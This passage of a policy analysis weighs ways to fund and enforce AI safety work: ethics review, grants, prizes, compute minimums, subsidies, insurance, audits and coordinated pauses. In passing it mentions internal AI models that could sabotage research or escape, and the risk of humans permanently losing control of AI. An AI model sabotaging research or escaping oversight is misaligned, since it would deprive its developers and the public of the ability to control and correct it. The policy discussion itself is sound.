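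The conference also let reviewers flag papers for ethical problems. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), ethics advisers examined 13 papers with good technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic data set. Removing a data set changes the research itself, but the seven papers were less than 0.4 per cent of those accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks whether the authors have discussed possible harms. The 2020 statements therefore mainly changed what people wrote, although nobody recorded how many researchers chose a different project because they would have to write one.

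Clearer evidence came later from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) identified 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, of which 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. It traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared that version with the original submission.

| What the authors changed after the flag | Papers |
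|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors made no relevant change or changed only how they described the work. Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after a rejection. One author they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to talk, so the interviews illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is.

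The 17 per cent of papers with real changes could overestimate the effect of flagging, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons and the study has no comparison with unflagged papers. It could also be an underestimate, because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. About 1,400 of the rejected or withdrawn papers had no confirmed later version. If authors had abandoned just 100 of these for ethical reasons, the share with real changes would rise from 17 to 32 per cent.

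Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier flags on their paper. In most of the 25 cases only one reviewer had raised the concern, so a new panel could easily miss it. If one reviewer in four would notice a problem, a panel of four will miss it 32 per cent of the time. Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before the main experiments, when authors can still change their plans without much extra work.

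### Grants that depend on addressing risk

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review intervenes before research starts. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, designed it for an AI institute that funds research at the university. Ordinary ethics boards wouldn't have been suitable because, under American rules, they must protect study participants and are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results.

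Applicants submit a short statement with their grant proposal, in which they name the main risks to society, give a principle for reducing each one, and explain how the project will follow that principle. After the institute chooses the proposals it likes, a panel from fields such as computer science, history, medicine and philosophy reads their statements. The panel can point out other risks, suggest a collaborator or ask for a better plan. The institute releases the money once the process is complete.

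The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for further discussion of all the large proposals and 29 per cent of the small ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

This is better evidence that research changed than any of the conference studies provide, but it relies on the researchers' own accounts. People who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite about the process, although Bernstein and colleagues had researchers from outside the panel and the institute conduct the interviews. A funder could test the effect by sending a random half of its proposals through the review and asking outside experts to compare the finished designs without knowing which had been reviewed.

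The effect on existential risk is even less certain. Dual use was among the panel's most common concerns, but so were harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data, which are easier for a small university project to correct. A panel might persuade a team to test its medical program on more kinds of patients without knowing whether the team's new training method will help a company build a dangerous system ten years later. The review also constrains only people who need the funder's money, as do the federal limits on risky biology.

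### Prizes for safety tests

A funder can offer a prize for a good safety benchmark and pay only if someone produces one. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks leads, announced SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes. No published study appears to show how many entrants would have built their benchmarks anyway, so the competition's effect on what people research is unmeasured.

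Prizes are limited because researchers have to pay for the work before they know whether they will win. The whole SafeBench prize fund would cover less than a tenth of the $3 million search for a rare failure described earlier. Prizes therefore suit cheap tests and people who already have a salary and access to computers.

A well-chosen prize condition can exclude ordinary capability work. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Nobody could win by relabelling a test on which performance improves with scale, a problem with many safety benchmarks. The organisers gave 11 third prizes and decided that no entry deserved a first or second. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 tasks on larger models, and performance on six of the tasks eventually began to improve again. The prize produced new tests of the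 kind the organisers wanted, but many of the weaknesses were less lasting than they had seemed.

### Fellowships and government grants

Fellowships are meant to bring new people into safety research. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months, and Anthropic also runs a fellowship. Some former fellows now work on safety, but applicants are already interested in the subject, and many might have entered the field without a fellowship.

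A fellowship programme could estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. Suppose 70 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second work on safety three years later. The fellowship would then have led about one fellow in five to work on safety who otherwise would not have. If the figures were 70 and 68 per cent, it would mostly be rewarding people for work they would have done anyway. No one has published such a comparison, so the effect of fellowships on research is unmeasured.

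According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers feel they have to work in industry because universities can't match companies' spending on AI and only the developers have full access to the best models. A fellowship may therefore train people for the companies' own safety teams, which is useful but does little for the topics that companies prefer to avoid.

Government grants could fill some of that gap. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme for research on safe learning systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, with an initial £15 million for outside researchers and some computing support. By late 2026, the British projects were little more than a year old at most, so it was too soon to judge their results. Like the newer grants from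 Coefficient Giving and Thinking Machines Lab, these programmes clearly pay for safety research, but it is unknown how much of that research would have happened without them. If half of the British money went to work that would have been funded anyway, the £15 million would pay for only £7.5 million of new research.

### Could universities hire and promote differently?

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2012) asks universities not to judge researchers by the prestige of the journals they publish in, and more than 20,000 individuals and organisations have signed it. Following it would help a safety researcher whose best work is a piece of software or a warning to a company. But a committee that reads the work itself may still prefer a striking gain in AI performance.

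Registered reports make it easier to publish a careful search that finds nothing. A journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. In a 2021 comparison of psychology papers, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 per cent of ordinary papers confirmed their first hypothesis, but only 44 per cent of registered reports did. Researchers may choose the format when they expect a negative result, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a student who spends a year looking for sabotage in a model would run much less risk if a journal had already agreed to publish the results. AI conferences would have to adapt the format, because a model may be out of date before the study is finished.

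Universities could also give credit for work that researchers responsibly withhold. A hiring committee might ask two trusted experts to read a secret paper and report on its quality. Withholding work would then do less harm to researchers' careers, but the policy could also reward people for exaggerating how dangerous their findings are. The experts would therefore need to judge whether secrecy was justified as well as whether the work was good.

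Like larger safety grants, these reforms would give people a reason to relabel capability work. If a university reserves ten professorships for AI safety, a researcher who makes models follow instructions more reliably can present the same papers as alignment work, and may sincerely believe they are. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* argues that competition for grants already pressures scientists in general to behave unethically. Researchers whose ICLR papers were flagged likewise found it much easier to change their wording than their methods.

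Prestige may steer people in the same direction without any dishonesty. In the LessWrong debate about interpretability, someone who teaches mathematics at the University of Melbourne predicted that academics who moved into safety would tend to choose dual-use topics, because those have the highest status. This person still wanted to recruit them, since they would otherwise work on capability. Another participant objected that capability researchers will give the most prestige to whatever speeds up their work.

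If a reward depends only on a paper's title, most of the people who receive it will have changed only the title. A university or funder can limit this relabelling by asking applicants what they will do differently if they get the job or grant. It can also ask them to report capability gains alongside safety gains, and decide on promotion several years later, when it is easier to see who used the work and for what. This would be slow and would require judges who understand the research.

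## What rules and payments could make safety worthwhile for companies?

Relabelling would also undermine a law that required companies to spend more on safety. But unlike grants and prizes, a law binds every rival at once, so a company can obey it without falling behind. Governments can also pay for safety work or charge companies for the risks they create.

### Minimum shares for safety

In a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least one third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the rule applied to research compute, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold from the 6 per cent it estimated for one week in July 2026.

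The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote minimum shares of their total compute to serving outside customers and to safety research. For example, minimums of 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety would leave 5 per cent for capability research. This is much stricter than the proposal in *Science*, which would let a company spend twice as much on capability as on safety. The company could still earn money from its existing models. Raising the customer minimum to 100 per cent would amount to a pause in capability research.

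A minimum set as a percentage limits capability work less as a company's compute grows. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of its compute, and its total compute doubles every six months. After about 20 months, capability research will use as much compute as it did before the cut. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure what the models can do and adjust the minimums.

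Companies could also try to get around the customer minimum, for example by buying training data that an outside firm generated with their own models. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data.

### Who would define safety spending?

If a company could decide what counted as safety, it could meet a 25 per cent minimum for safety work by relabelling its work on making models follow instructions. A regulator would struggle to object because it would know less about that work than the company does.

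The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding most of this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they count towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Sharing benefits with rivals usually discourages safety research, but here it would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research.

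Publication may also deter a company from running safety experiments on its newest model if the code would reveal how the model works. Experiments on older models may be less useful. The proposal lets companies withhold such secrets from publication but gives outside auditors access to the full records. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability, and rise once the rules seemed to work.

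Even honest safety research could speed up capability considerably. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on capability research. That would double the effective amount of capability research, since its proposed direct share is 5 per cent.

A minimum for safety compute also can't ensure that the research is any good. A company could use up its quota by running a familiar test many times and publishing the results. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies donate the compute to outside safety groups instead, which might use it for topics that companies avoid. But a rule about compute gives companies no reason to hire more safety researchers.

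### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A company can give safety research more compute by taking it from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) compares these options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using a model of one company during the same 18-month takeoff period as Gan's race model. At full speed, capability research gets 50 per cent of compute, safety 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent, and the modelled chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

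Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later month less dangerous. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, after allowing for that knowledge, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed H is 1.39, which gives the 75 per cent. The speed at which the company learns about safety depends on safety's share of compute, s:

speed of learning = ½ + ½√(s/5%).

A learning speed of 1 is the rate when the company is at full speed and gives safety 5 per cent of its compute. Half of that learning comes from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on safety compute, which has diminishing returns, so tripling safety's share from 5 to 15 per cent speeds up learning by only 37 per cent.

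In Gan's main comparison, customers can lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, cutting their share of compute from 45 to 35 per cent and giving the difference to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58 per cent. The chance falls to 51 per cent if the company instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and gradually returns to 5 per cent. Early safety work does better because the knowledge gained protects against more of the later danger, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up.

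The paper's main result is the reduction from 75 to 51 per cent, which requires no delay in capability. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. H falls by about half in both cases.

Taking compute from capability research would give safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends. With Gan's main numbers, the extra compute for safety should come from customers' share if they could use more than about 64 per cent of all compute after the takeoff period. If they couldn't, some should also come from capability research, because customers would gain less from the period ending early.

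Where a company should get extra compute for safety also depends on how much capability research already uses. When research uses a lot, losing one percentage point slows it less. In Gan's model, once research uses more than 64 per cent of compute, the company loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

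These results assume that safety work doesn't also advance capability. Gan tests what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares without knowing whether that assumption holds. If it holds, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best informed choice, but if safety work does advance capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Even the best available rule can leave people in great danger, because if the danger continues after the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule is 99 per cent.

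The paper is a preprint by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing and reports checking all of it. As in the race model, the 75 per cent and the 18 months are illustrative, and Gan chose many of the other numbers. The model assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the shares. It supports early spending on safety more strongly than any particular minimum.

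### Subsidies

A subsidy can make safety cheaper for a company, but it can also help the company race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine how the price of compute affects companies that divide it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a company a greater chance of winning the race. Performance p and safety s are

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

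where X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on each. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as a company uses more. The last number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A company avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are identical, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a company has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If a subsidy lets it double its compute for both purposes, that chance rises to 83 per cent when θ is 0.5 but falls to 74 per cent when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real companies, so a government can't tell from the model whether cheap compute would help.

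In the model, a very large subsidy to a single company makes disaster unlikely because rivals can no longer compete, so the company can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. Even a very large subsidy could fail if the company wants more powerful AI for its own sake, and it would leave that company with enormous power.

Whether it is safer to subsidise the more worried company depends on what the companies disagree about. If one believes that safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more worried company. But if they disagree about how costly a disaster would be, it can be better to subsidise the less worried one. The subsidy lets that company keep up while cutting fewer corners, and its more worried rival is reluctant to cut corners even without a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues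 checked these findings by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them mathematically.

A government could subsidise only safety research, but the money might still fund capability research. Suppose a company already spends $100 million a year on safety and the government offers to pay half. If the company keeps total safety spending at $100 million, the subsidy frees $50 million that it could spend on capability research. The government could avoid this by paying only for spending above the company's past level, but that would reward companies that had previously neglected safety. It would also have to define what counts as safety spending.

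A tax on AI chips could fund safety research, an idea Gan attributes to the economist Charles Jones. By Jensen and colleagues' reasoning, the tax itself would reduce risk if safety becomes much harder as performance improves. Otherwise, the tax could make companies less safe, and the research it funded would have to make up for that.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, while insurance makes it pay in advance through premiums. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance and save the public $50 million a year on average. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution, which would save it only $5 million a year.

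If the law required the company to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. Taking the precaution would then save the company $20 million a year after paying for it. The law has to require the insurance because no company would choose to pay a $100 million premium to avoid an average loss of $10 million.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether the company took the precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The company then loses even its original $5 million incentive to be careful. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it meets safety standards, and make it pay part of any loss.

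Evidence on insurance from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a 2019 study of oil drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that requiring insurance improved outcomes. Trout also notes that American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers competing for customers have also set premiums too low, and some insurers have encouraged companies to satisfy formal requirements or hide information instead of reducing risk.

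Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders, where market discipline is weakest. He recommends a law requiring a few large AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The law would stop a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the company would be paying premiums to itself.

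A shared insurer could also pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. In the earlier example, a method for catching sabotage would cost $100 million to develop and save each of five companies $40 million. An insurer that covered all five would save $200 million in claims, so it would gain by developing the method. It would also have no competitor to undercut its premiums. But it would have few past accidents on which to base those premiums, and companies that owned it might press it to keep them low.

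Neither liability nor insurance can make a company pay in full for causing human extinction. No one would be left to sue or to hear the case, and if people survived but permanently lost control over AI, courts might be unable to enforce judgments. Insurers have the same limited incentive as the companies they cover, because they would never have to pay claims for a catastrophe that destroyed them too. Insurance therefore reduces existential risk only where the precautions that prevent insurable accidents also prevent existential catastrophes.

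The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. For example, suppose a type of failure causes a $1 billion accident 99 times in 100 and, the other time, a $1 trillion catastrophe whose damages the company couldn't pay. Adding about $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would make companies take the risk of catastrophe into account. But a court would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and such large damages would give companies another reason to hide accidents. The extra damages also wouldn't help if the catastrophe came without any smaller accidents first.

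### Audits, disclosure and whistleblowers

Rules and premiums affect a company's choices only if someone can find out what it does. Suppose a company can save $500 million by breaking a safety rule. If it has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it. If inspectors raise the chance to 50 per cent, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much of the access that employees have. They can examine unreleased models and compare the company's public claims with its internal records. They could also check how the company divides its compute. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But these commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on the company for access has a reason not to offend it.

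Employees can notice things that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers could be sufficient to check how companies use their compute, if penalties are harsh enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers. Workers in other roles may see the same dangers without the same protection.

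Legal protection also doesn't compensate an employee whose report lowers the value of her shares, but rewards could help. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and a similar scheme for AI could make reporting worthwhile even for an employee with valuable shares.

State laws have moved from disclosure towards audits. California and New York require companies to publish information about their safety practices, and Illinois's SB 315 covers outside audits. Anthropic supported all three measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but by June 2026 Amodei was arguing that transparency was no longer enough. A company with a weak safety policy can pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that policy, so the value of audit laws depends on what auditors must test.

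Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments require independent evaluations and regular risk reports. Governments could also block dangerous models and impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself, which makes the proposal more credible. But it already does some of what they would require, so it might find compliance easier than its rivals would.

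The European Union already has stronger powers than these state laws provide. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose AI, test their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If breaking the rules earned it $1 billion, it would profit on average unless the chance of the full fine was at least two in three. The Commission has less control over a model that a company uses only internally, even though such a model could sabotage research or escape.

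The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary. Six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have independent auditors assess their controls, and set up board committees to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research. A company that broke its promises might get bad publicity but would face no legal penalty under the accord.

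### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down lets a company delay a model without falling behind the other signatories. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could start with the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps require its rivals and foreign governments to take part.

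In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown, and easier for employees to sign because it doesn't require their own company to stop first.

The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One option in the project's proposals for American regulation would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would have outside assessors estimate the existential risk each company poses, which would have to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. A company that reduced its risk could then develop AI faster. However,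 the assessors would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and companies would press them for low estimates.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. It would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage any company that passed one to move resources into safety or into new uses for existing AI. This should appeal to people who doubt the danger will appear, since it would require little of companies that never reached a threshold. But Anthropic has already found it hard to tell whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its own policy.

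#### Competition law

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they do any good. Companies that agree to sell less can charge more, and AI companies could use safety as an excuse for such an agreement.

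Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four kinds of pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. In each, a company that finds a dangerous capability in a model stops work on it, and others stop developing similar models until it is safe to continue. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

| How companies commit to pausing | Risk under American competition law |
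|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| They agree with one another to pause | High, because courts could treat it as a plain agreement to limit output |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits the others' output |
| The law requires them to pause | Largely disappears |

A voluntary pause carries the least antitrust risk for companies, but they are also the least likely to keep to it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

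A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages it caused, so lawyers may advise companies not to take the chance.

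Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the same uncertainty may prevent much less drastic cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Congress could remove the uncertainty about pauses by requiring companies to pause at defined levels of danger, though Felstead considers this unlikely soon. For safety research, a Lawfare article suggests that the competition authorities announce they will weigh the benefits of good-faith cooperation before condemning it. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary price-fixing.

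#### Verification and foreign rivals

Even a legal agreement would fail if companies could cheat. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Large training runs are relatively easy to detect, and Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one for customers. But a company could use a pause to prepare data for its next model or think of ways to make its current models more efficient.

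The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, and would have less to copy after a stop. They might also steal whatever American companies built by racing, in which case a slower pace with better security could leave the United States further ahead.

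Because these estimates are uncertain, the AI Futures Project's fallback is to let American companies speed up again if China is about to overtake them, which would work only if the government noticed in time. Suppose China needs 12 months to catch up, officials take three months to recognise that it is close, and American companies need another three to return to full speed. The government would then have to start its review after six months, leaving it only half the year it expected to gain.

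An agreement that included the United States and China could provide years of extra time, but it would leave both countries with many chips that they weren't using for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, either country could switch those chips to capability work and advance faster than before. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would give each side a way to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed. American companies and officials would have to accept that threat to their own data centres.
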